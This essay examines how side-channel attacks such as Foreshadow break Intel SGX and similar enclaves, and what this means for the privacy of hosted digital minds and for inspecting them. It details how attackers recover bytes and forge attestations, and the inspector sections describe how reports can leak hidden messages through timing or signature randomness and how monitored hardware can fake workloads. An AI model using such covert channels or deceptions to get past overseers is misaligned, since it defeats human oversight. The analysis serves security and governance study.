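# Side-Channel Attacks on Secure Enclaves and the Privacy of Minds Hosted in Them

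## Enclaves, side channels and the minds they might host

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated environment inside a computer, designed so that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter the enclave's memory. The industry calls the hardware features that create enclaves a trusted execution environment (TEE), though much of the literature, including the article *Enclaves in the Clouds*, uses the two terms interchangeably. Cloud companies rent enclaves to customers who want to run software on someone else's machine without letting the host, meaning whoever owns or operates that machine, look inside.

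Most of those customers have a database or a set of keys to hide, but a hosted mind would have more at stake. A hosted mind is a person or other being with interests in privacy that runs as software on a host's machine. The usual example is a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain did. Nobody has built one. Assuming such minds could exist, the question here is how well an enclave could keep their thoughts from the host. All of a mind's memories and current thoughts would be data in the machine's memory, open to anyone who could read that memory and make sense of it.

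Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, often through side channels. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation, such as its power draw or use of the processor's caches, that lets an observer infer secret data.

### What an ordinary host can see

Encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, leaving it in memory in plain form during that time. On a cloud machine, the customer's software usually runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor divides the physical machine among several such guests. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, a host that controls the hypervisor can read and write any part of memory, choose which physical memory stands behind each address the guest uses, control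 the guest's devices, and pause, snapshot, resume or move the guest at will. Even the registers, which hold the values the processor is currently working on, are saved to an area the hypervisor can read each time the guest pauses. Cloud providers restrain their staff with background checks and access audits, but the access remains. A host could read, edit or copy a mind on such a machine with ordinary system administration tools.

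Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, call the general problem secure remote computation, which means running software on a computer that an untrusted party owns and maintains, with some guarantee of secrecy and correctness. One answer is fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. In the mid-2010s, they judged that it worked for only a limited family of computations and was too slow to be practical. Enclaves are a compromise in which the customer trusts the chip's maker, and the chip keeps the machine's owner out of the enclave.

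Even in theory, enclaves offer limited protection. Asad and colleagues name three guarantees for AMD's version: the host cannot read the guest's memory, change it undetected, or pass off another program as the guest. The guarantees do not cover availability, because the host can switch the machine off, so a mind in an enclave would run only for as long as the host let it.

### One enclave, from loading to storage

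The order of events is clearest for SGX (Software Guard Extensions), Intel's older enclave technology. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, by Anati, Gueron and colleagues at Intel, described SGX while the company was still developing it.

The host's own software copies the program and its starting data, page by page, into the enclave's protected memory. As Costan and Devadas point out, the host therefore knows everything the enclave contains at the start, and any secret has to be added later. The host could load a general-purpose emulator this way, but a particular mind and its memories would have to be added afterward to stay private.

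During loading the processor computes a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of what the host has put in. SGX keeps a log of each page's contents, its position and its security settings, and runs the log through a hash function, which turns any input into a short value that changes if the input changes at all. Once the host declares the enclave complete, the processor fixes the value and disables that method of loading. AMD's chips build their measurement up one page at a time. Simplified, the rule is

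m(i) = H( m(i−1), H(contents of page i), address, page type, permissions )

where H is the hash function SHA-384 and the last m is the measurement. Since each step takes in the result of the one before, loading the same pages in a different order gives a different answer, as does changing a single byte.

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is trustworthy. The chip will measure an emulator with a back door as accurately as one without. Somebody has to inspect the source code, compile it in a way that always produces the same bytes, and calculate the expected measurement. The launch measurement also doesn't cover anything loaded afterwards, which in this case would include the mind.

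Attestation gives the measurement to an outside party. It is a signed statement by the chip that a particular program is running in a genuine enclave at a stated patch level. The outside party, perhaps a trustee acting for the mind, first sends a random number. The enclave creates a new public and private encryption key pair and requests a report that includes a hash of the random number and the public key. The processor adds the measurement and its own patch level. In SGX, a special "quoting enclave" then checks the report and signs it with a key that chains back to the manufacturer. The trustee verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and checks that the hash covers the random number, which rules out an old report.

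The report ties the public key to that one enclave, so the trustee can encrypt the mind's data knowing that only the enclave can decrypt it. The host only carries the messages. Costan and Devadas describe the same step as a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a key over a line that others can read. One side sends g^A, the other sends g^B, and both compute the shared key g^(AB). The chip's signature covers both values and the measurement, so the host cannot substitute its own value.

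While the enclave runs with its secrets inside, the processor blocks the operating system, the hypervisor and attached devices from accessing its memory. The enclave's data is unencrypted only within the processor package, and hardware encrypts it before it goes to the memory chips. When an interrupt stops the enclave, SGX saves the registers inside the enclave and replaces their contents with dummy values before the operating system takes over.

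Encryption alone would not stop a host from restoring an old encrypted page or swapping two pages. AMD's design therefore adds a table that records each physical page's owner and the address where it belongs, which the hardware checks whenever the guest accesses its private memory. The guest is supposed to get either what it last wrote or an error. The host still decides when the enclave runs and which physical memory it occupies, and many attacks on enclaves start from that control.

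An SGX enclave loses its contents when it stops. To preserve data, the enclave can seal it, which means encrypting it under a key that only the same enclave on the same chip can derive. The encrypted data can then be stored on the host's disk. The developer chooses what counts as "the same enclave". Anati and colleagues describe one policy that ties the key to the enclave's exact measurement and another that ties it to whoever signed the program.

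Both policies carry risks for a hosted mind. Under the first, an updated emulator could not open the old memories unless the old version were still available to transfer them. The second makes updates easy, but whoever signs the emulator could also sign a later version that decrypts the stored mind and outputs its contents. SGX's designers also proposed a single value, controlled by the platform owner, that goes into every key on the machine, so that an owner selling or lending a computer could cut off access to its sealed secrets. A host could change the same value to make a stored mind inaccessible until it chose to restore the old one.

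### Protected programs, protected machines and GPUs

SGX protects a single program. It is attractive because it has a small trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the enclave's security guarantees to hold. This base consists of the processor, its firmware and the code inside the enclave, and excludes the operating system.

Two later technologies, Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel calls the protected machine a trust domain and defines it as a guest whose memory and processor state stay confidential from other software, including the host's hypervisor, except for what the guest shares. Customers can move large existing applications into such an enclave without the division into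 trusted and untrusted parts that SGX requires. However, the trusted computing base is much larger because it includes the guest's operating system. An attacker who can send the guest malicious input can exploit a flaw in that operating system inside the enclave, just as they could outside one.

An assurance that a machine "has SEV" is not enough, because the versions of AMD's SEV before SEV-SNP were weaker. Plain SEV encrypted a guest's memory but left its registers readable by the host whenever the guest paused. The next version, SEV-ES, encrypted the registers but still let the host replace or rearrange pages of memory.

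According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel announced in October 2026 that its forthcoming Diamond Rapids server processors would be the last to include SGX, and that support for existing SGX machines would last into the early 2030s. Intel attributed the decision to how customers use the cloud. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interpreted it as an implicit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. TDX and SEV-SNP are both current. Intel (2026) issued a revised TDX specification in November, and AMD's fifth-generation EPYC server processors now host one of Google's confidential AI systems. A mind that moved into an enclave today would most likely live in a protected virtual machine, although much of the research on attacks concerns SGX.

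A mind hosted in an enclave would probably need more than a central processor. Large neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, and an enclave that had to hand its data to an unprotected GPU would protect very little. Nvidia's confidential computing mode provides an enclave on the GPU, as a companion to TDX or SEV-SNP. In the arrangement Intel described in 2025, TDX guards the data on the central processor, the GPU's own enclave guards it on the accelerator, and TDX Connect protects the link between them. Nvidia was then planning to support the underlying standard on its Blackwell generation of GPUs. AMD's counterpart is Trusted I/O. The accelerator must prove its identity and firmware to the guest before it can read the guest's private memory directly. Anyone checking such a system has to verify both devices and the connection between them.

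### The families of attack

The makers of these chips exclude much from their security guarantees. Asad and colleagues list side channels and invasive physical attacks among what SEV-SNP does not cover. They also note an oddity in the design, which treats the cloud company as hostile when it operates the hypervisor but relies on the same company not to tamper with the hardware in its keeping.

Transient-execution attacks exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, based on a guess, and cancel them if the guess is wrong. The cancelled instructions leave traces, typically in the cache, from which an attacker can recover data the instructions accessed. Foreshadow, published in 2018, read the memory of SGX enclaves this way.

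In access-pattern and timing attacks, the host observes which pages of memory the enclave uses, how long operations take and which parts of a shared cache the enclave disturbs, without ever seeing the data. If a program does one thing when a secret bit is 0 and another when it is 1, the pattern reveals the bit. A host that interrupts the enclave often enough can follow its execution almost instruction by instruction, a technique known as single-stepping.

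Power attacks work because a chip's electricity use varies slightly with the data it handles. The attacker does not always need a measuring instrument, because many processors report their own power consumption to software. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists a flaw in that reporting feature among its fixes for autumn 2024. On fourth-generation Xeon server chips, both SGX and TDX needed the fix.

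An attacker can also induce faults by disturbing the chip, for instance by briefly lowering its voltage, and then use the resulting error to extract a key or get past a check. This method is more active and, strictly speaking, not a side channel.

A memory-bus interposer is a device fitted between the processor and its memory to record or interfere with the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but current designs encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time. An attacker who can guess some of the data can therefore build a table matching ciphertexts to data. Intel (2025) acknowledged that academic researchers had done this on its processors, up to and including the Xeon 6 line, and repeated that it regards physical attacks of this type as out of scope.

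Enclaves also fail because of ordinary programming errors. Intel's guidance has 24 columns covering flaws that Intel disclosed between February 2024 and February 2026, and several are errors of this kind, such as code in the TDX module that reads or writes outside its proper area of memory.

### The nearest existing cases

None of this has been tested on a hosted mind, but two current uses come close in different ways. The first is confidential inference, in which a provider runs an AI model inside enclaves so that the operator of the machines cannot read customers' inputs or the model's answers. In November 2026 AMD announced that its processors were powering the host machines for Google's TPU 8tx, an AI accelerator system. AMD described it as the first cloud system of its type with confidential computing enforced in hardware (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*).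 Google chose AMD's processors over its own server processor, Axion. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, this was probably because Google's audited confidential software runs only on x86, the processor family that AMD and Intel share.

Providers offer confidential inference to protect the customer's privacy, not for the model's sake. In engineering terms, it is still the closest existing thing to hosting a mind in private. It runs a very large network across processors and accelerators, and is meant to hide the network's working state from the data center's owner.

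The other case is TEE_HEE, a 2024 experiment by members of Nous Research and of the Teleport and Flashbots teams. TEE_HEE was an AI agent (a program built around a language model that acts without step-by-step instructions) with an account on the social network X and a cryptocurrency wallet. Its makers wanted to settle whether a person was secretly doing the posting, a doubt that every such account raises. A developer who has seen a password cannot prove that they have forgotten it. So the team ran the agent in a TDX enclave, which replaced the account's passwords with new ones that no human had seen and produced an attestation naming the account. Outsiders could compare the attestation with the published source code.

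This arrangement showed that an enclave can give software sole control of its own keys, in a way outsiders can verify, as long as the hardware's security holds. The team deliberately limited the arrangement. The enclave released the credentials to a human administrator after seven days, and the team noted that it could shut down the single machine at any time.

The agent's makers held that its memory and reasoning could be public as long as nobody could tamper with them, and that only its accounts and keys needed to be secret. The language model ran outside the enclave. Each time the agent had to decide what to post, it sent a query to OpenRouter, a third-party service that gives access to language models, and the team trusted that service to run the model faithfully.

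## Deciding what must stay private, and from whom

A hosted person would want to hide much more than the passwords and keys that TEE_HEE's makers protected. How strong an enclave the person needs depends on what they are hiding, who is looking for it, and whether they could recover from a leak.

### Why a mind would fear theft

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy run by brain emulations, where anyone with a mind's file and blank hardware can make another copy of that mind. He expects most emulations to fear mind theft, the copying of a mind without its permission, because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments.

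A thief with a working copy could torture it without the original finding out, or force it to work. Hanson doubts that slavery would pay well, because he expects competition to push emulations' wages close to the cost of running them, leaving little for an owner to take. Low profits would weaken the commercial motive, but they wouldn't deter a thief who wants revenge or information.

A thief who wanted the copy's secrets could question it, restore it to its saved state when it refused to answer, and try another approach, as often as he liked. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes similar methods for vetting the loyalty of emulations: exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. Theft would also threaten employers' investments, because in Hanson's economy they train one emulation and then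 copy it many times, and a thief would get years of training without paying for it.

Stealing one copy of a mind also endangers its other copies. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that experiments on exact copies could identify psychological weaknesses, and that an attack perfected this way would work on every other copy of the same mind.

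An attacker needs nearly the whole mind in working order to torture or enslave it, but can learn secrets from fragments. It therefore helps to consider the parts of a mind separately.

### What a mind can replace after a leak

A cryptographic key is the easiest secret to replace after a leak, because the mind or its trustee can generate a new one. This works well for a key that signs messages or opens an account, but badly for a key that encrypts the stored mind. The host keeps the encrypted file on its own disk, so it can keep an old copy after the key changes and use the leaked key to decrypt the mind.

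The mind's structure is the connectome of an emulation (the map of its neurons and the strength of their connections) or the weights of an artificial network (the numbers set by training). If the structure is stolen, the mind cannot replace it as it would a password, because any change large enough to make the stolen copy useless would probably make the mind a different person.

In a brain emulation, long-term memories would sit largely in those same connections, but leaking them does a different kind of harm. Unlike a telephone tap, which picks up only later calls, one snapshot of a mind contains everything it still remembers, including what other people told it in confidence. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) note in *NDAI*, a paper on selling inventions without giving them away, that Pythagoras could not have told someone his theorem and then made them forget it if they didn't pay.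 Similarly, deleting a memory from the original mind would not remove it from a thief's copy. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, and each one would be another complete snapshot to guard.

A mind's momentary state, what it is thinking and feeling now, goes out of date almost at once, though a recorded thought can still embarrass or incriminate. Reading that state may not require a full theory of how brains encode thoughts, since Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. A thief who has both the structure and the momentary state can resume the mind mid-thought.

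The timing of a mind's activity reveals less at any one moment than it does over time, as observations build into a record of when the mind works, rests or becomes agitated. The mind cannot erase that record by changing its habits later.

The number of copies also changes over time, and an outsider who knows it has some idea of the group's earning power and of how many places there are to look for a poorly guarded copy. The mind also has an interest in knowing the number. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copying history, and a host that secretly ran an extra copy would falsify those records without reading any of the mind's thoughts.

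Even an enclave with perfect hardware would not protect what a mind reveals by talking to people. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that builds an accurate model of someone's inner thoughts from their public behavior alone.

### Who might be looking

The weakest adversary is another tenant, a customer whose software runs on the same machine. That software has no special privileges, but it may share caches and other parts of the processor with the enclave. The host's software can do much more, since it decides when the enclave runs and where its memory is placed. Someone with physical access, such as a technician or a burglar, can attach equipment to the machine. Chip vendors exclude this type of attack from their guarantees.

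The vendor is in a different position because the enclave's security starts with secrets inside the chips it makes. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that enclaves still require trust. It says a cloud provider and a hardware vendor would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees, and that a user who thinks this unlikely can have high confidence in them. This overstates the protection, because many of the vulnerabilities researchers have found in enclaves can be exploited without the vendor's help.

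A state can order a host and a vendor under its jurisdiction to cooperate, so it may not need anyone to volunteer. It could also tamper with chips during manufacture. *If you can't trust then verify*, a proposal for checking AI treaties, reports that decades of arms-control talks never produced a chip design that both the United States and Russia would trust. The fear of tampering was reasonable, because researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuitry for an optical inspection to find.

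One answer to an untrustworthy vendor is to use several. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting a secret among enclaves from different providers so that any k of them can reconstruct it but k − 1 cannot. They then ask when it would pay k providers to cheat together. If each faces a chance p of detection, and all of them escape only if none is detected, a secret of value ω is safe as long as

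ω ≤ k · C · (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

where C is the penalty each provider pays if the group is caught. With an even chance of detection, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to C, while a group of three can be trusted with one worth 21 times C.

The idea works less well for a mind than for an invention. The formula compares the thieves' gain with their penalty and leaves out the harm to the victim. The gain could also be enormous, since the employers Hanson describes might copy one trained worker a million times. Splitting could protect the key to a stored mind, but current enclaves would need the mind's data unencrypted inside the processor to run it.

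The table pairs each secret with each adversary. Each entry lists the main ways that adversary might learn that secret, which a mind would have to check before moving into an enclave.

| Secret | Replaceable after a leak? | Another tenant | Host's software | Someone with physical access | Vendor, or a state that controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Yes, but files under the old key stay readable | Processor leaks, cache timing | Processor leaks, memory patterns, power readings | Memory bus, voltage faults | False attestation, altered firmware |
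| Structure | No | Processor leaks | Stolen storage key | Memory bus, stolen storage key | False attestation, altered firmware |
| Memories | No, and one snapshot exposes the whole past | Processor leaks | Stolen storage key, memory patterns during recall | Memory bus, stolen storage key | False attestation, altered firmware |
| Momentary state | No, but it soon goes out of date | Processor leaks, cache timing | Memory patterns, power readings, rewinding | Memory bus, power measurement | False attestation, altered firmware |
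| Rhythm of activity | Only for the future | Competition for shared hardware | Visible by default | Power measurement | Little without the host's help |
| Number of copies | Only for the future | Little | Visible for the copies it runs | Little beyond one machine | Requests for certificates, if it handles them |

A state with enough money or legal power could use any column. Structure and memories are the only two rows marked "No" without a qualification about time. They need the strictest standard, because a single success by any adversary is permanent.

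### The case for an overseer

Some people who want to look inside may have a good reason. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can host digital minds, including privately owned computers. Otherwise someone could create a mind, imprison it, mistreat it and copy it against its will, all on one machine and without anyone else knowing. They suggest that digital minds may need an equivalent of child protective services.

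Their other reasons include dangerous or criminal AIs, and ordinary wage and safety laws, which would have to apply inside computers if most people lived there. They also worry about "mind crime," in which a powerful AI creates morally significant beings within its mind and abuses them. Preventing that might require monitoring a mind's private thoughts.

Enclaves make the problem worse because the hardware protects whatever program someone loads, whether the mind inside is there willingly or as a prisoner. A captor who wrote the enclave's program could include a way to control the victim, while the hardware kept rescuers out.

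The case for a private inner life is just as serious. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe Emma, an imaginary emulation whose developers constantly monitor her thoughts, usually without her knowledge, to make sure she is safe. They count this as one of ten wrongs done to her and compare her to the citizens of a futuristic totalitarian state. The developers could train Emma to agree to the monitoring, but Bradley and Saad object to consent that rests on earlier deception and brainwashing. In the story, surveillance also makes other wrongs possible, since developers who can see an unwelcome belief can delete it. Shulman (2010) described the political form of this danger. A government staffed by loyal copies could assign one watcher to every resident and use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism."

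Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, is more concerned with the overseers' own conduct. He discusses Anders Sandberg's proposal to give emulations strict privacy, legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, and perhaps encrypted or tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski objects that the people enforcing these protections would be as self-interested and as poorly informed as the people they are meant to restrain. Some of his evidence comes from child protection, which Bostrom and Shulman use as a model. A number of studies in that field found that mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing.

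Chomanski would prefer competing protection agencies, which emulations could pay for and leave if dissatisfied. This would suit a mind with an income and the freedom to leave, both of which a captive lacks. However, Chomanski thinks rival agencies would have an incentive to search for hidden laboratories.

Much of this disagreement is about whether captors or officials are the greater threat. Bostrom and Shulman's argument seems strongest for minds that cannot call for help. It is much weaker for a mind that chose its enclave, controls its own keys and can speak freely to an outside trustee.

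### An inspector that forgets

A possible compromise is an inspector that sees everything, reports only violations and forgets the rest. Shulman proposed a version for treaties between states that distrust each other. Joint teams of emulations from every side would work inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. They would look for violations, and any member could raise the alarm alone. Their messages would be public, and short enough to prevent hidden codes. The teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state, losing whatever they had learned.

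Hanson has police "spurs," short-lived copies made for a single task, study private information and report only the crimes they find. He also describes a "safe" in which copies of two people can share a secret and send out a single bit, which tells the originals whether the second copy was persuaded. Bostrom and Shulman apply the same approach to inspecting private hardware and suggest publishing the inspector's source code.

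If the inspector is itself a person, its treatment matters too. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as a part of their lives they chose not to remember, not as a death. But Bradley and Saad count the routine deletion of Emma's copies among the wrongs done to her. Using a program without feelings as the inspector would avoid this problem, if it could judge well enough.

Nobody has built such an inspector for minds, but Trask and colleagues have tested something with a similar structure. Google wanted to keep an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, private from outside evaluators, who wanted to keep their test questions private from Google. After each side had checked the enclave's attestation, they put the model and the questions into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. Under the scheme, code runs only with both sides' approval, the evaluators receive only aggregate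 results, and the enclave then shuts down. The only special power of the party that launches the enclave is the ability to turn it off.

A mind would need to know exactly what program it was letting in. Trask and colleagues use public source code that anyone can recompile and check against the attestation, so one honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. The vendor's firmware is closed, so everyone still has to trust it.

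The inspector also needs proof that it is examining the real mind, because the host might show it a contented decoy. Skeptics of an international AI slowdown raise a similar worry about treaty monitoring. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* summarizes their argument that a state could fake workloads on hardware it controls by extracting keys or flipping bits with a laser.

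A matching measurement does not guarantee good behavior, either. An inspector able to recognize cruelty would probably be a mind or a large neural network, and the behavior of either is hard to predict from its code. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for "treaty bots," AIs that enforce agreements between rivals, where one side might plant a flaw too subtle for the other to find. They suggest that the less sophisticated side design the bot and the more sophisticated side inspect it. Here the mind's trustee would supply the inspector and the government would check it, which works only if the trustee can build a good enough inspector.

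A report of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b possibilities, so a one-bit report about a mind reveals very little, but many such reports together can reveal much more. An overseer free to choose its questions could use twenty yes-or-no answers to single out one possibility among about a million. One answer a day for ten years would yield about 3,650 bits, enough for a few hundred characters of text. A cap on what is reported would therefore have to cover the mind's whole life, and the mind would need to know the questions in advance.

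A report's timing and signature can also leak information. An inspector that could choose among 1,024 moments to send its answer could convey ten extra bits, so it should send reports on a fixed schedule. Many digital signatures include a random number, which a dishonest signer can choose to encode a hidden message. A scheme that allows only one valid signature for each report would prevent this. The count of questions asked must also survive a restart, since a host that could rewind the inspector could otherwise ask it a new question each time.

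Under a strict cap, a rescuer who receives a single bit meaning "violation" does not learn what happened or who did it, and the accused has no specific allegation to answer. A second stage with wider disclosure seems unavoidable, and someone would have to decide when to open it.

**The inspector must not have a side channel of its own.** Forgetting keeps the inspector from revealing what it saw later, but the host can still observe the inspector while it works. *An Algorithmic Framework For Differentially Private Data Analysis on Trusted Processors* (2018) describes a program that counts records by category. The program accesses a different counter for each category, so an observer who sees those accesses can tell which category each record belongs to. Similarly, an inspector that spent longer on suspicious memories would reveal where they were.

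A corrupt inspector could deliberately leak what it finds through its timing and memory access. *Sanctorum* (2018), a design for more strongly isolated enclaves, still allows an enclave to leak its own secrets through the timing of its access to shared resources. The safest inspector would take the same time and access the same memory whatever it found, which means doing the work of the most thorough inspection every time.

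### Inspection without a shared chip

All of this assumes an enclave that both sides trust. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a way to avoid that assumption, called the Glass Perimeter and based on a draft by Naci Cankaya. Each side uses its own computers, which exchange data only as light, through optical fiber and splitters that contain no electronics. The inspecting side's computer sits in a sealed room at the data center, where it receives a sample of the AI's work and the model's weights, then reruns the calculation. Only a signed verdict leaves the room, and the data center's owner reads it first.

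Sampling would make inspection less intrusive, but it is poorly suited to detecting the abuse of minds. If n random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95% sure that less than about 3/n of the activity breaks the rules. Three hundred clean checks could therefore miss violations that occur up to 1% of the time, or 14 minutes a day. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could experience ten days of torture in those 14 minutes.

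Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same conscious program produce twice as much experience. If so, an inspector that reran a mind's computation to confirm its suffering would cause the suffering again. The inspector would also need a complete copy of the mind, which is what the mind was trying to protect. An inspector would do better to watch the original run.

A mathematical proof might reveal even less than an inspector does. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims of the form "there is some confidential data w for which the test D accepts x and w." A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that the claim is true and reveals nothing else about w. Here, w could be the mind's memories and x a public rule. But someone would first have to write D, and nobody has a precise test for whether a mind is being mistreated. The paper also cites earlier results that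 limit how far short proofs can verify some computations of this kind, even when privacy is not required.

Scale is a further obstacle for enclaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that they were better suited to limited checks on a single GPU than to verifying the training of a frontier model. The pilot by Trask and colleagues was a limited check of this kind. Inspecting a mind spread over many processors would be a much larger task.

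### Leaky hardware as oversight

Because enclaves leak, investigators could in principle use the leaks to find abused minds, so oversight might not require anyone to build in special access.

A side channel gives access to anyone who can mount the attack, authorized or not. The host is usually best placed to do it, since it controls the machine, and the host may be the abuser. An intelligence agency could probably manage it too, but an underfunded welfare service might not, and a captive's friends almost certainly could not. Nothing in the attack limits how much it reveals or makes the attacker delete what they learn, and it may leave no record that a court could examine. It is also unreliable for rescue, because a careful captor can install the latest fixes, while a careless but innocent host leaves its residents exposed.

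Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the risks of brain emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can protect their processor time, and more likely to destabilize world politics if that time is easy to steal. Weak hardware would thus give an overseer more crimes to find.

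The suggestion is more plausible for coarse signals from outside the machine. Chomanski wonders whether protection agencies could find secret emulation laboratories by monitoring energy use. High energy use might reveal a computation big enough to be a mind without exposing its thoughts, and could justify sending an inspector. It could not show whether the computation was in fact a mind or how that mind was being treated.

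Even someone who fully accepts Bostrom and Shulman's case for monitoring has reason to want secure enclaves. The forgetting inspector would run on the same kind of hardware as the mind it examined, and if that hardware leaked information, the host could learn whatever the inspector had learned from the mind.

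## Checking whether the processor leaks memory contents directly

Many side channels reveal only hints about what an enclave is doing, but some attacks recover the actual bytes in its memory. For a hosted mind, those bytes would include its memories, its structure and the keys that protect both. Memory encryption does not stop these attacks, because they take decrypted data from inside the processor. Anyone choosing a machine for a mind would have to find out whether the processor has such a flaw and whether the maker has fixed it.

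### How a cancelled instruction leaves a trace

Fetching one value from main memory can take a processor as long as hundreds of simple operations. To avoid sitting idle, it runs later instructions while an earlier one waits for its data, which is called out-of-order execution. It also uses speculative execution, in which it predicts the path a program will take at a branch and starts down that path before knowing whether the prediction is right. The processor carries on if it guessed correctly and rolls back its changes if it didn't, as Silberstein (2019) explained in a lecture on these attacks.

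After a rollback, the registers and memory look as if the cancelled instructions had never run, but the cache does not return to its earlier state. The cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that keeps copies of recently used data. If a cancelled instruction loaded data into it, that copy stays there, and a program can detect it because reading cached data takes much less time than reading from main memory.

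An attacker can use this difference to get a secret out of instructions that the processor cancelled. Suppose those instructions read a secret byte and then use its value to choose and read one of 256 slots in an array, one for each value a byte can have. The processor cancels both reads, but the chosen slot remains in the cache. The attacker then times a read of every slot. The cached slot takes much less time to read than the others, and its number is the secret byte.

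The timing trick only carries the secret out. The attacker also needs a way to make the processor feed forbidden data to the cancelled instructions. Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, did this on Intel processors that enforced memory permissions only when an instruction was about to complete. Until then, an ordinary program could briefly use data belonging to the operating system.

SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, seemed immune to Meltdown, but researchers published a way around its protection within a few months. When outside software tries to read enclave memory, an SGX processor returns a dummy value in which every bit is 1 instead of raising an error, so the cancelled instructions have no secret data to pass on. Journalists and at least one security company had taken this protection as evidence that enclaves were safe.

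### Foreshadow, step by step

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that software outside an SGX enclave could read everything inside it. Two teams found the flaw independently. One reported it to Intel on 3 January 2018 and the other on 23 January, and they published together in August.

The flaw is in how the processor translates the virtual addresses that programs use into physical ones. It does this with a page table, which the operating system maintains. Each entry in the table has a "present" bit that records whether the page is currently in memory. On an SGX machine, the processor then checks whether the software requesting the page is allowed to access it. But if the present bit is off, the processor abandons the translation before reaching the SGX check.

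*Foreshadow-NG* (Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) explains that the processor should have stopped after abandoning the translation, but it still looked up the physical address left in the faulty entry in the first-level cache, the smallest and fastest one. If the data was there, the processor passed it to the instructions waiting for it. Weisse and colleagues suspected that Intel had designed the cache lookup to run alongside the translation to save time.

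The attack recovers one byte at a time. The attacker first gets the secret into the first-level cache, then marks its page as not present and clears the 256-slot array from the cache. The attacker's program then tries to read the secret. Address translation fails, but the cache supplies the real byte, and the instructions that follow use it to pick a slot. The processor then detects the error and cancels these instructions. The attacker catches the error and times access to each slot to learn the byte.

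Any program can mark a page of its own memory as not present through an ordinary request to the operating system. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues therefore warned in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (2019) that SGX could not protect secrets even from other cloud customers on the same machine. A hostile host could do more, because it had better ways of getting secrets into the cache.

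The conference slides for *Foreshadow* list three of those ways. The host can interrupt the enclave just after it has used the data. It can also run the attack alongside the enclave on the same processor core, since Intel's HyperThreading lets two programs share a core and its first-level cache. The most powerful method doesn't require the enclave to run. SGX lets the operating system move encrypted enclave pages out of protected memory when space is short, then move them back. When a page came back, the processor decrypted it and left all 4,096 bytes in the first-level cache, so the host could read the enclave's entire memory by moving pages out and in.

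A host could therefore pause a mind and read its memory while the mind could neither change nor react. When resumed, the mind might notice only that an outside clock had jumped forward, and it would probably find no evidence of the attack. Van Bulck and colleagues said that the attack leaves no trace in typical log files, and that an attacker who controls the operating system could probably edit the logs anyway.

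Careful programming did not prevent the attack. Van Bulck and colleagues targeted enclaves that Intel's experts had written. These enclaves had no obvious security flaws and erased sensitive data as soon as possible. From Intel's quoting enclave, which signs attestations, the team extracted the key used to seal its stored data. They used that key to decrypt the machine's private attestation key, then used the attestation key to sign false statements that a genuine enclave was running. They reported that Intel's attestation service accepted the forgeries.

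One stolen attestation key threatened every SGX user. Intel had designed its signatures so that nobody could tell which machine had made them, which protected the privacy of machine owners, so a thief could use a single key to sign attestations for any number of fake enclaves until Intel revoked it. A mind's trustee who relied on such an attestation would encrypt the mind for what looked like a safe enclave and send it to the thief.

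An attacker with stolen sealing keys could also decrypt an enclave's stored data, change it and seal it again, and the enclave would accept the altered version as its own. A host could use this to edit a stored mind's memories between sessions.

### Intel's fix and what it left to the user

Operating systems received updates against related attacks, but these could not protect an enclave from its host, since the host controls the operating system. Intel had to fix SGX with new microcode, low-level software that changes how the processor carries out instructions. According to Weisse and colleagues, this microcode empties the first-level cache whenever an enclave stops running and after the operating system moves an enclave page. Intel also planned changes to the silicon of later chips.

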